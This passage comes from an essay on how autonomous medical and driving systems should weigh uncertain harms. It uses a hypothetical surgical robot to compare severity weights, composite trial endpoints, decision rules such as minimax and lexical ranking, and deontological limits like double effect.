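Hooker and Kim make a related objection to fixed weights on moral duties. In their example, a company can please its shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. If one shareholder gains 1 unit, a penalty of 2 for violating the manager's autonomy is enough to forbid this. If 10,000 shareholders gain 1 unit each, the penalty must exceed 10,000, although the wrong done to the manager is the same. A machine with one patient may have the same problem if it adds up gains across hours instead of people,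 because enough hours of slightly better comfort could then outweigh a small risk of a grave injury.

Up to a point, people do accept a tiny risk of severe harm for a small benefit. They drive to the shops for milk even though they could die in a crash, and a patient might reasonably accept a tiny risk for better sleep. The results look wrong mainly when the severity scale is too narrow. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, a high-severity violation is only four times as bad as a low-severity one. If it were a hundred times as bad, with weights of 0.01 for low severity and 1.0 for high, the two agents would have risks of 0.004 and 0.10.

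### Composite endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers know this problem well from trials with composite endpoints, which count a patient as having an event if any one of several things happens, such as death, a stroke or a hospital stay. *Are component endpoints equal?* explains that deaths in heart trials have become rare, so showing a difference in survival takes many patients and a long follow-up. Adding other events makes a trial smaller and cheaper.

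A composite outcome usually counts each event as 1, so the most common component has the most influence. In many trials that is also the mildest. According to *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*, clots below the knee largely determined the result of CRISTAL, a trial of clot prevention after joint replacement, because they were the most frequent component, with 129 events. The composite in DREAM, a drug trial in people at risk of diabetes, combined death with new diabetes and improved mainly because fewer people developed diabetes. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* finds the same dependence on frequency in recent trials for chronic kidney disease.

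The following invented trial, with 1,000 patients in each group, shows how bad this can get. No patient has both events.

| | Deaths | Minor clots | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Standard care | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The composite falls by a third even though deaths rise by half. If a death counts for more than five clots, the new treatment is worse.

Trials also tend to count only each patient's first event. An artery that closes again early in a hospital stay can therefore count for more than a death later in the same stay, as *Contemporary Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia Care in the United States* points out about trials of devices for blocked leg arteries. A composite can also combine effects in opposite directions. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a sedating drug that improves pain and sleep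 but makes it harder for patients to function.

*Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* argues that the case for composites is strongest when the components matter about equally and the treatment affects them in the same way. The harms an autonomous machine has to compare rarely meet those conditions. But most of these examples are evidence against equal weights, not against weights in general. If one death counted as much as 20 clots, the invented trial's totals would be 650 for the new treatment and 500 for standard care, correctly showing that the new treatment does more harm overall.

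### Counting one injury twice

A long list of harms can count the same damage more than once. Suppose the designers of the surgical robot list the heat injury under CAUTERISE as nerve damage, with a severity of 60, then add the resulting weak hand as a separate harm, with a severity of 50. The expected harm of CAUTERISE rises from 7.8 to 12.8, which ranks it as more harmful than CLAMP, at 12. If the 60 already allowed for the weak hand, the ranking has changed even though the patient's prospects have not.

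Giving full weight to both an injury and its consequences counts the same harm twice. Correlation between harms is not enough to cause this error. Expected harms add up correctly even if two injuries always occur together, provided that having both is as bad as the sum of their severities.

This kind of overlap is one reason Klonoff and colleagues kept only four of the seven standard glucose statistics. Time in range, which they dropped, had a correlation of −0.91 with time spent very high, so penalising both would have counted much of the same high glucose twice. Fitting the weights together, as they did, also helps because a regression divides the weight among overlapping measures. It can't do this reliably when two measures are nearly the same, so designers still have to prune the list. *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of advice on trials,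 reports that a composite's components should be biologically related but not highly correlated.

Counting only the worst violation, as Rabanser and colleagues do, also prevents double counting, but a task with three separate severe violations then scores the same as a task with one.

### Value judgements

In the bleeding example, WITHDRAW has the lowest expected harm partly because death has a severity of 100. If the designers rated death above 156 and left the other severities alone, CAUTERISE would come first. The heat injury has a severity of 60, so anyone who considers death more than 2.6 times as bad as that injury should disagree with the robot's choice. Many people would, but they could not tell from the scores of 5 and 7.8 that the choice depended on this ratio.

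The usual defence of explicit scores is that nobody can avoid such judgements. A surgeon might refuse to put a number on death, yet wait for help when the chance of death while waiting is 5% and cauterise when it is 10%. If the surgeon accepts the other severities, waiting at 5% implies a severity for death below 156 (since 0.05 × 156 = 7.8), and cauterising at 10% implies one above 78. More generally, if someone's choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rationality, some set of weights reproduces all those choices. An explicit score at least shows the weights, so patients, hospitals and courts can dispute them.

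This is a good argument, particularly for machines. A surgeon's choices may be too inconsistent to imply any one set of weights, but a programmed rule usually implies some, unless it never trades one harm for another. But it doesn't follow that a designer's weights are right, and the argument supports only scores whose makers publish and explain their weights. The arithmetic behind a risk priority number is visible, but it rests on an unstated judgement that a severity of 9 should count three times as much as a severity of 3.

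### Lost uncertainty

WITHDRAW's expected harm of 5 doesn't show how the harm is distributed or how reliable the estimated 5% chance of death is.

For a single decision with no chance to learn more, a machine that minimises expected harm can ignore uncertainty in its risk estimates. If the chance of death is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, using the average of 5% gives the right score. But ignoring the uncertainty fails in two situations common in medicine.

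First, the machine may be able to find out more. Suppose two-thirds of the robot's operations happen by day, when the chance that the surgeon arrives too late is 1%, and one-third at night, when it is 13%. The average is still 5%, so a robot that uses the average always withdraws. But at night WITHDRAW has an expected harm of 13, the highest of the three options. A robot that checked the time would withdraw by day and cauterise at night, reducing the average expected harm from 5 to about 3.3.

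Second, the same error affects every patient, so it doesn't even out over many patients the way bad luck tends to. If the designers assume a 5% risk of death and the true figure is 12%, about 120 of 1,000 patients will die instead of the expected 50. With a range next to each score, the hospital would know to check the estimate against its own records before relying on it for 1,000 operations.

### When the score becomes the target

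A score that summarises harm well may still be a poor target for a device to minimise. Because the Glycemia Risk Index ignores how far glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, a pump that minimised it would choose 20 minutes at 30 mg/dL over 40 minutes at 50 mg/dL. The index is also capped at 100, which a patient reaches by spending a third of the time below 54 mg/dL. Further lows do not raise the score after that, so minimising it would not require the pump to prevent them.

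Klonoff and colleagues designed the index as a summary for clinicians, although they note that engineers need a single well-defined cost function for automatic control. They also describe an older pair of glucose indices that use a smooth curve, so the penalty keeps growing as glucose moves further from normal. A pump would be safer with an uncapped curve like that.

People also try to improve the score rather than what it measures. Dean Franklin and colleagues complain that hospital teams end up trying to reduce their risk priority numbers instead of finding ways to protect patients. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise an agent's reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Splitting a score into several targets does not prevent this, because a machine can exploit gaps in each one. It helps more to judge the machine by something it isn't optimising, which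 for an insulin pump could be the number of seizures and emergency visits.

### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

Some researchers avoid numerical weights by ranking the outcomes. The best-known method is the win ratio, which dates from 2012 and has become popular in heart trials, according to *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* explains it with a trial that records deaths, strokes and returns to hospital. The analyst pairs treated patients with untreated ones and first checks which patient in each pair died earlier. If neither died, the analyst compares strokes, and if neither had a stroke, the analyst compares returns to hospital. The treatment wins a pair if the treated patient had the deciding event later or not at all. The win ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses.

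Ranking outcomes in a fixed order prevents an early minor event from hiding a later death in the same patient. It can also show which outcomes account for a benefit. *Treatment effects in contemporary cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* describes a reanalysis of ADVANCE, a large diabetes trial, in which cardiovascular death and kidney disease accounted for most of the treatment's effect. But the editorial also describes the fixed order as a possible limitation.

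A ranking doesn't stop common events from dominating either. In the invented trial above, pairing every treated patient with every untreated one gives a million pairs. Leaving out pairs in which both patients had the same event, the results are:

| Deciding event | Wins for new treatment | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 19,400 | 29,400 |
| Minor clot | 92,000 | 44,000 |
| Total | 111,400 | 73,400 |

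The win ratio is about 1.5 in favour of the treatment that causes more deaths. Death comes first in the ranking, but in most pairs of patients neither dies, so the comparison depends on minor clots.

The win ratio is even less suitable for choosing an action. In the bleeding example, WITHDRAW beats CLAMP in 95% of pairs, because a patient with no injury does better than one with tissue damage. WITHDRAW would still win if just under half of the patients died while waiting. Win ratios can also rank options in a circle. With the probabilities from the earlier tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics beat no treatment in 7 pairs out of 12, weak antibiotics beat strong ones in 7 out of 12, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics in 25 out of 36. The win ratio is useful for checking a trial's composite result, but it doesn't measure how much worse one injury is than another, which a machine needs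 in order to choose an action.

### Better weights and better checks

One way to measure how much worse one harm is than another is to ask people about trade-offs. Someone who would accept up to a 12% chance of death to avoid the clamp's tissue damage is in effect giving that damage a severity of 12 on a scale where death is 100. Because these severities reflect how much worse one harm is than another, it makes sense to multiply them by probabilities. Someone still has to decide whose answers to use. Klonoff and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have ranked the glucose records differently.

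If each harm has its own limit, a good average can't make an option with a grave harm acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, also lists the rate of catastrophic events separately from the rate of broken rules. In the bleeding example, a 1% limit on the chance of death would rule out WITHDRAW, however low its expected harm. But when no option is harmless, every option may exceed some limit.

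Reporting the components alongside the total takes little effort and keeps the total from masking differences between them. Klonoff and colleagues recommend plotting the low-glucose and high-glucose components on separate axes of a grid. The two patients who scored 76 and 75 are far apart on that grid. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index* analyses both components as well as the total. This helps the people who supervise a machine, but the machine still has to choose an option overnight.

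Designers can also test whether the machine's choice survives other plausible weights and probabilities. For the bleeding example, changing one number at a time gives these thresholds:

| Input | Original value | WITHDRAW stops having the lowest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of death | 100 | above 156 |
| Severity of heat injury | 60 | below 32 |
| Severity of clamp damage | 12 | below 5 |
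| Chance of death while waiting | 5% | above 7.8% |

An error in a single input would have to be at least 47% to change the choice, but smaller errors in two inputs can change it together. If death is 26% worse than the designers assumed and the heat injury is 26% less bad, WITHDRAW scores 6.3 and CAUTERISE 6.24, so CAUTERISE becomes the less harmful option. Tests therefore need to vary several inputs together. If the same option wins across the whole plausible range, nobody has to settle the exact weights. Otherwise, the designers know what to ask patients before the robot operates, which in this case is how much worse it is to die than to live with a heat injury.

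## Which decision rule should choose the action?

Even if patients had set every severity weight and good records had provided every probability, the surgical robot would still need a decision rule, a procedure that selects one option based on the possible outcomes of each. Sensible rules lead to different choices for the bleeding vessel. As before, CLAMP always does 12 units of harm, CAUTERISE does 2 (90% probability) or 60 (10%), and WITHDRAW does none (95%) or 100 (5%).

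| Rule | CLAMP | CAUTERISE | WITHDRAW | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | 12 | 7.8 | 5 | WITHDRAW |
| Least bad worst outcome | 12 | 60 | 100 | CLAMP |
| Smallest possible regret | 12 | 60 | 98 | CLAMP |
| Lowest average over the worst 10% of cases | 12 | 60 | 50 | CLAMP |
| Chance of death at most 1%, then lowest expected harm | 12 | 7.8 | ruled out | CAUTERISE |
| Lexical ranking, gravest harm first | neither death nor heat injury | 10% heat injury | 5% death | CLAMP |

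### Averages and worst cases

If the numbers are right, no rule does less total harm over many patients than minimising expected harm. Over a thousand bleeds, total harm would be about 5,000 units under WITHDRAW and 12,000 under CLAMP. The main objection is that an average can hide rare but severe outcomes, as Wongpiromsarn (2026) warns in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*. The choice also depends on the weight given to death.

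The minimax rule chooses the action with the least bad worst outcome, so it needs no probabilities. Even if nobody knows how often the surgeon arrives too late, CLAMP guarantees that no patient loses more than 12 units. But the rule would choose CLAMP even if the surgeon were late for only one bleed in a million, and the other 999,999 patients would lose tissue that a surgeon could have saved. It also can't choose between options when each has some chance of killing the patient, however small, as in most real operations, because their worst outcomes are the same.

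Engineers who use worst-case rules therefore restrict which cases count. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) describes an insulin controller that keeps glucose within safe limits under the worst meals and estimation errors, for every patient within a specified range. It needs no model of the individual patient, and its designers tested it on two simulators. The guarantee is useful, but it holds only within the range the designers set. To set it, they have to decide that larger meals are too unlikely to plan for, so they still rely on a judgment about probability.

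Minimax regret compares each option with the best one for the same patient. WITHDRAW's regret of 98 (100 − 2) arises when the surgeon comes too late and cauterising would have gone well. Like minimax, this rule ignores probabilities, but it handles unpreventable deaths better. If one patient in 10,000 has a hidden condition that is fatal whatever the robot does, every option has a worst outcome of 100, so minimax ranks them all equally. Minimax regret still ranks CLAMP first, because no option has any regret for that patient.

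The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice. Suppose dose A does 0 units of harm to patients who clear the drug slowly and 10 to those who clear it fast, while dose B does 6 and 5 units, respectively. The largest regret is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the rule chooses A. If dose C is added, which does 12 and 0 units, the largest regrets become 10 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C, and the rule switches to B.

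A compromise between averages and worst cases is to measure only the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk is the level of harm that a given share of cases does not exceed. At 95%, WITHDRAW has a value at risk of zero because exactly 95% of patients are unharmed, so the measure does not reflect what happens to the other 5%. Conditional value at risk includes them by averaging the harm across the worst cases. The worst tenth under WITHDRAW consists of the 5% who die and another 5% who are unharmed, so the average is 50.

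Averaging the harm in the worst cases accounts for both how bad and how likely they are, which makes it more sensible than minimax when the probabilities are reliable. But someone has to choose what share of cases to average. The rule selects CLAMP at 10%, switches to WITHDRAW above about 42%, and doesn't select CAUTERISE at any share. It also leaves out what happens to patients outside that share. If a fourth option left 90% of patients unharmed and did 13 units of harm to the rest, averaging the worst 10% would still select CLAMP, which averages 12 units there, even though CLAMP injures every patient.

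### Limits and lexical rankings

A limit on the chance of death avoids having to assign death a numerical harm value, and a hospital can check it by counting deaths. A 1% limit rules out WITHDRAW, and CAUTERISE has the lowest expected harm of the remaining actions.

Near the limit, a small change in the estimated chance of death can make the robot choose an action with a much higher expected harm. If the chance of death under WITHDRAW were 0.9%, the robot would withdraw, with an expected harm of 0.9. At 1.1%, it would have to cauterise instead, with an expected harm of 7.8, almost nine times as high.

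Under lexical ranking, the robot compares options on the gravest harm first and considers the next gravest only to break a tie. CLAMP and CAUTERISE tie on death, so CLAMP ranks higher because it cannot cause a heat injury. With this rule, nobody has to decide how many burns are as bad as a death, and no number of mild harms can outweigh a grave one.

But it lets even a tiny difference in the risk of death decide the choice. If clamping carried a one in a million risk of death and cauterising carried none, the robot would cauterise, accepting a 10% chance of a serious heat injury to avoid a risk that most patients would ignore. Two estimated probabilities are also hardly ever equal, so the robot would rarely consider any harm other than death, and noise in the estimates could determine which action it chose.

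Treating small differences in death risk as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose options X, Y and Z have death risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and scores for other harm of 3, 2 and 1. If the robot ignores differences in death risk of less than one percentage point, Y beats X and Z beats Y because they do less other harm. But X beats Z because its death risk is 1.2 points lower.

A fixed threshold avoids the circle. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), each ranked rule has its own measure of risk, ρ, and its own threshold, γ. The score of an option under a rule is

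excess risk = max{ρ − γ, 0}

Every option below the threshold scores zero, so these options tie and the choice between them depends on the next rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that this ordering never produces a cycle of preferences. The 1% limit on death is a simple case, with one threshold applied first and expected harm compared second.

Wongpiromsarn's main example shows how much depends on the risk measure. A self-driving car approaches people on a pavement at 15 metres per second. If it keeps its speed, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some people take the slowing as an invitation to cross, but the impact is softer. With harm measured as the square of the collision speed, the figures are:

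| | Chance of collision | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |

Keeping speed causes less harm on average than slowing, but its worst case is more severe. Braking hard or moving over by a metre would prevent any collision but break less important rules about traffic flow, comfort and lane keeping. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no single choice is best, because each of the four ranks first under some combination of risk measures and thresholds.

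In one of those combinations, the car uses the worst case and a threshold between 175 and 225. Slowing gently then counts as fully acceptable, and the car chooses it over hard braking because it disturbs traffic less. The car accepts a 1% chance of hitting someone at about 13 metres per second, although it could have avoided the collision altogether. A medical system can make the same mistake if its threshold for acceptable harm still allows injuries.

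### When every option breaks a limit

If the designers also limit the chance of a serious heat injury to 5% and the chance of lasting tissue loss to 20%, every option breaks at least one limit.

| Harm | Limit | CLAMP | CAUTERISE | WITHDRAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Serious heat injury | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Lasting tissue loss | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When every option breaks a rule against harming the patient, an ordinary optimiser reports that the problem has no solution and stops. According to *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), earlier methods for planning a robot's movements either found a plan that met the whole specification or reported failure. The paper's method instead looks for the least-violating plan, which keeps the most important rules when they cannot all be kept.

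Which action violates the limits least depends on how the violations are compared. WITHDRAW exceeds its limit by 4 percentage points, CAUTERISE by 5 and CLAMP by 80. Choosing the smallest excess selects WITHDRAW, which breaks the limit on death. Multiplying each excess by the severity of the harm gives 4 for WITHDRAW, 3 for CAUTERISE and 9.6 for CLAMP, which selects CAUTERISE. Ranking the limits by severity, with death first, selects CLAMP, which breaks only the lowest-ranked limit.

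Weighted sums like the second method are common, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that they cannot select some of the possible compromises. Suppose three options break two limits by 0 and 10, by 10 and 0, and by 6 and 6. One of the first two options always has a lower sum than the balanced third option, whatever the weights. This is not a problem if the weights and violations measure harm accurately, but designers who want the balanced option cannot get it by adjusting the weights.

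Many recent controllers relax their limits in a fixed order instead. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) has the designer list the allowed relaxations in advance, from least to most serious. A neural network then predicts whether each one would make the problem solvable. In *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), a robot arm working close to a person must keep its distance from their hands and head. When it cannot do both, it may relax the limit for the hands.

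Dropping a limit can do needless harm, though. Once the tissue limit is gone, no remaining limit stops the robot from clamping a whole artery when a small branch would do. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) describes a method that avoids this by violating each limit as little as possible, in order of priority. The method starts with all the actions that satisfy the top limit and keeps those that violate the second limit least. From those, it keeps the ones that violate the third limit least, and so on. If all the limits are compatible, the result is the same as for an ordinary controller.

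Their solver was fast enough to resolve conflicts among six levels of limits in a real-time driving application, which is encouraging for medical controllers, since they also have little time. However, the method returns an action only if at least one action satisfies the top limit. When every option exceeds the top threshold, Wongpiromsarn's excess-risk rule still selects the one that exceeds it least. If all three of the robot's options had a death risk above 1%, the robot would take the one with the lowest risk, so tiny differences in that risk would again affect the choice.

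### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) builds this idea into the whole specification of a self-driving car. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, and a rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. No outcome counts as infeasible, so if all the outcomes are terrible, the car has to "choose the least catastrophic option".

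For each rule, designers should decide in advance what a machine should do when it has to break that rule. If a rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to speed gets the same score however much it speeds. Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how long the car exceeds the limit, or both how long and by how much. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to the body, so that the car still brakes when it can no longer stop in time.

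A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. In one example from Censi and colleagues, neither keeping to the lane nor keeping clear of an obstacle has priority, so the rulebook leaves some paths unranked and the developers may choose between them. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate, with developers filling the gaps. This division of labour is attractive for medicine too, but it would leave developers to make some decisions about patients. If a regulator ranked death first but left heat injuries and tissue loss unranked, the manufacturer would in effect choose between CLAMP and CAUTERISE.

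Tests on the road and in simulation show that such methods can make a machine follow its priorities, though they don't show that those priorities are right. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a self-driving golf cart that overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its lane. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested a controller on a scene with two pedestrians and two parked cars. A candidate path broke three rules, including the most important one, by 0.01. The controller found a path that satisfied that rule and broke two others, by 0.124 and 0.111.

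### Ranked limits in medicine

Radiotherapy has used ranked rules for years. Every plan harms the patient, because radiation that reaches a tumour also passes through healthy tissue. *Voxel-based automatic multi-criteria optimization for intensity modulated radiation therapy* describes planning with a priority list. Limits with priority 0 are hard, which means the software may never relax them. The other limits are soft and are ranked by clinical importance.

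Fjellanger, Hysing and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE*, used a "wish-list" with hard limits, including limits on the highest dose to the spinal canal and to the nerves of the arm. The main goals ranked below these limits, with covering the tumour first, then sparing the lungs, heart and oesophagus.

The wish-list also limits the effect of tiny differences. In a first round, the software improves each goal only to a target value before moving to the next. In a second round, it improves each goal as far as it can, except those for which the clinicians have marked a value as sufficient. Without these stopping points, the software might give the heart a much larger dose to spare the lungs a trivial one.

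For 26 patients with lung cancer, the automatic plans reduced the median dose to the heart from 9.0 to 8.1 gray and to the oesophagus from 20.3 to 18.5 gray, compared with plans made by experts. Doses to the tumour and lungs were similar. The ranking explains only part of the reduction, because the software also chose better beam angles, and the study did not compare side effects. In two patients, both the expert and the automatic plans slightly exceeded the hard limit for the spinal canal. The researchers judged this acceptable because the excess affected only very small volumes at the edge. An autonomous system would need a rule for deciding when to accept such an excess.

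A planner can also be more cautious about some harms than others. *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy* (Kong, Huiskes and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for ten patients with throat cancer. For the highest doses to the brainstem, spinal cord and several other structures, the planning software accounted for 21 scenarios in which the patient lay slightly out of position or the protons travelled too far or not far enough. For average doses to the salivary glands, it used only the scenario with no such errors. This seems sensible, because a brief error can permanently damage the spinal cord, while small errors in an average dose matter less. But radiotherapy planning software has hours to compute a plan, and a person can inspect the result.

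An example from surgical robotics acts faster but is at a much earlier stage of development. In *Suture Thread Modeling Using Control Barrier Functions for Autonomous Surgery*, Forghani, Raval and colleagues (2025) modelled a needle and thread that magnets move through a dish 35 mm wide. The controller may relax the limits that describe how the thread stretches and bends, but never the one that keeps the needle and thread out of obstacles. An absolute limit works here because a needle outside a stationary obstacle can always obey it by stopping, but stopping is not safe when a patient is bleeding.

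### Rules written for robots

Machine ethics researchers have proposed simpler rules, including one that the roboticist Alan Winfield describes in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot simulates the consequences of each possible action. If a nearby person would be equally safe whatever it does, it takes its default safe action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the person, even if that means bumping into them to keep them out of a hole. In tests with a virtual hole and a second robot standing in for the person, the robot rescued the second robot every time. With two robots to rescue, it sometimes dithered and saved neither.

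Winfield's rule correctly treats doing nothing as an action with consequences, but it does not define "least unsafe" when the outcome is uncertain. If the surgical robot simulated only the most likely result of each option, it would withdraw, because the surgeon usually arrives in time, but if it simulated the worst result, it would clamp. Winfield's rule therefore has to be combined with one of the rules in the first table.

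Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) designed software agents that rank ethical principles by how serious it is to break them, work that Woodgate and Ajmeri list under "Do No Harm". An agent chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if it has no ethical plan, and then it chooses the least unethical one. Engineers can prove mathematically that the agent will always follow its ranking, given what it believes. But the agent has to judge whether a plan breaks a principle, and a 5% chance of death does not fit a yes-or-no answer. Depending on whether the agent counts that chance as killing, WITHDRAW is either the worst plan or possibly the only ethical one.

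Derek Leben's proposal uses maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the version for self-driving cars, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action and maximises the lowest chance. This protects a person from being sacrificed for small gains to many others. With only one patient, the rule reduces to maximising that patient's chance of survival. It rules out WITHDRAW, which gives the patient a 95% chance, but cannot choose between CLAMP and CAUTERISE, because neither can kill the patient. Minimax over outcomes can choose between them, so the two rules differ despite their similar names.

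### Whose attitude to risk?

People differ in how much risk they will accept, and a machine acts on behalf of more than one of them. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine could stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a user or clinician, or for a designer or regulator who settles thousands of similar decisions at once. Thoma argues that these two points of view can require different decision rules even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and on how bad each outcome is.

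In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. Refusing the gamble looks unreasonable, however, when a designer has to fix the choice for 100 such cases. The certain option then saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

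The same happens with harm. Thoma imagines a car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Across 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

The bleeding vessel fits this pattern. A patient who dreads dying might rather lose some tissue for certain than face a 5% chance of death. But a hospital that expects 1,000 bleeds can expect 50 deaths if it always chooses WITHDRAW, and CLAMP would do less total harm only if there were more than 120. If the cases are independent and the 5% estimate is right, that many deaths will practically never occur.

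Thoma assumes that the cases are independent and the probabilities precise, but a designer can rarely be sure of either. A wrong estimate affects every patient, so a designer has a reason for caution that the individual patient does not. This is a reason to test the rule against a range of estimates, but not to clamp when the estimates are reliable.

The conflict between patient and designer also depends on where the severity weights came from. If they came from the patient's own choices between risks, they already reflect the patient's attitude to risk. Minimising expected harm then follows that attitude, and adding a worst-case rule would count the patient's caution twice. If the weights came from clinicians who rated how bad each injury is, they don't reflect the patient's attitude to risk, and Thoma's problem remains.

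For machines that act for individuals, Thoma suggests letting users set the level of risk or, if nobody knows a person's attitude to risk, using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A patient could choose the level before a planned operation, which respects the fact that reasonable people disagree about risk. But if the cautious default made the robot always clamp in an emergency, 1,000 patients would suffer 12,000 units of harm instead of about 5,000, and many of them would have preferred to wait for the surgeon.

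Thoma sees drawbacks in both points of view. Designers whose machines follow individuals have to accept results they know are almost certainly worse overall. If machines follow designers instead, companies or governments take over decisions that people used to make for themselves, and users have to live with choices they would have refused. Thoma also thinks it is unfair to hold one party responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the other's point of view. For example, a surgeon who would have clamped should not take the blame when the manufacturer's robot withdraws and the patient dies.

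Some devices, such as insulin pumps, make so many decisions for one patient that small errors largely average out over that patient's life. The patient, like the designer, then has good reason to want the lowest expected harm from routine doses. But severe low glucose can cause brain damage or death, which later doses cannot offset. The patient could therefore reasonably want a separate limit on the chance of severe low glucose over the whole year, even if that means somewhat higher glucose on most days.

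## May a machine cause one harm to prevent a worse one?

The decision rules described so far compare options only by what might happen to the patient. That suits consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Deontologists think that people's rights, and others' duties towards them, limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better result. To them, it can matter who causes an injury, whether anyone intended it and whether the patient agreed to it.

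In the original bleeding example, WITHDRAW causes less expected harm than CLAMP, so it can be the right choice on both views. To separate them, suppose it is night, the surgeon arrives too late one time in five, and the burning tool has failed. CLAMP still causes 12 units of harm for certain, but WITHDRAW now has an expected harm of 20. A consequentialist would clamp, even though the machine would then injure the patient itself, whereas if it withdrew, any death would result from bleeding it failed to stop.

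### Doing harm and letting it happen

Deontologists typically hold that the duty not to harm people outweighs the duty to help them, on the grounds that people are not there to be used for the benefit of others (Lazar and Graham, 2019, *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*). If someone fails to prevent an injury because the rescue would be too burdensome, it may still be true that the victim ought not to have suffered it. But if morality permits someone to inflict the injury, it endorses that injury to some degree.

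This distinction favours WITHDRAW, but few deontologists would accept a one-in-five chance of death to avoid damaging some tissue. A duty not to harm can be outweighed, and here the injury protects the person who suffers it.

Withdrawing may also do more than allow harm, because it leaves a task unfinished, which Hutler and colleagues would sometimes count as causing harm.

The best-known attack on the distinction between killing and letting die comes from the philosopher James Rachels. In 1975 he described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other enters the bathroom meaning to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction does not matter morally in itself. He argued that killing usually seems worse because killers usually have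 worse motives.

The example does not prove that the distinction between action and inaction never matters, because it could still matter in other cases. But Rachels's explanation fits machines well. A robot has no malice when it clamps and makes no personal sacrifice when it stays to help, so two common reasons for judging action more harshly than inaction do not apply.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of medieval Catholic theology, concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. It permits such an act on four conditions:

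1. the act is not wrong in itself;
2. the person intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one, and there is no less harmful way to achieve it.

The standard medical example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing it might shorten the patient's life. The doctor may do this because the morphine, not the patient's death, relieves the pain.

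CLAMP meets the first three conditions. Closing a vessel is an ordinary surgical act, and its purpose is to stop the bleeding. The tissue dies from loss of blood supply, but its death does not help stop the bleeding, and the clamp would work just as well if another vessel kept the tissue alive. The fourth condition depends on how often the surgeon is late. The clamp is justified if the surgeon is late one time in five, but it is harder to justify at one time in twenty, because calling for help then does less expected harm. In this example, double effect gives the same answers as expected harm.

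Amputation is a harder case because the third condition seems to forbid it. A surgeon who removes a gangrenous foot intends to remove it, and the removal is the means of stopping the infection. Catholic theologians permit the operation under a separate principle, that a part of the body may be given up for the good of the whole. The third condition makes more sense as a ban on using one person to save another.

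Consequentialists object that intentions are relevant to judging people, not acts. If one doctor gives morphine to relieve pain and another gives the same dose in the hope of an inheritance, the second doctor is wicked, but both patients needed the drug. The objection is stronger for a robot, which may have no intentions to judge. Engineers could still check the third condition by removing the injury from the robot's predictions and seeing whether its plan would still work. Clamping would pass. A plan to kill one patient and give the organs to five others would fail, because without the injury there would be no organs to transplant.

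### Permitted but not required

The lesser-evil justification is broader than double effect. It permits someone to harm an innocent person if every alternative is sufficiently worse. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Many deontologists think that saving five justifies killing one, but probably not killing two.

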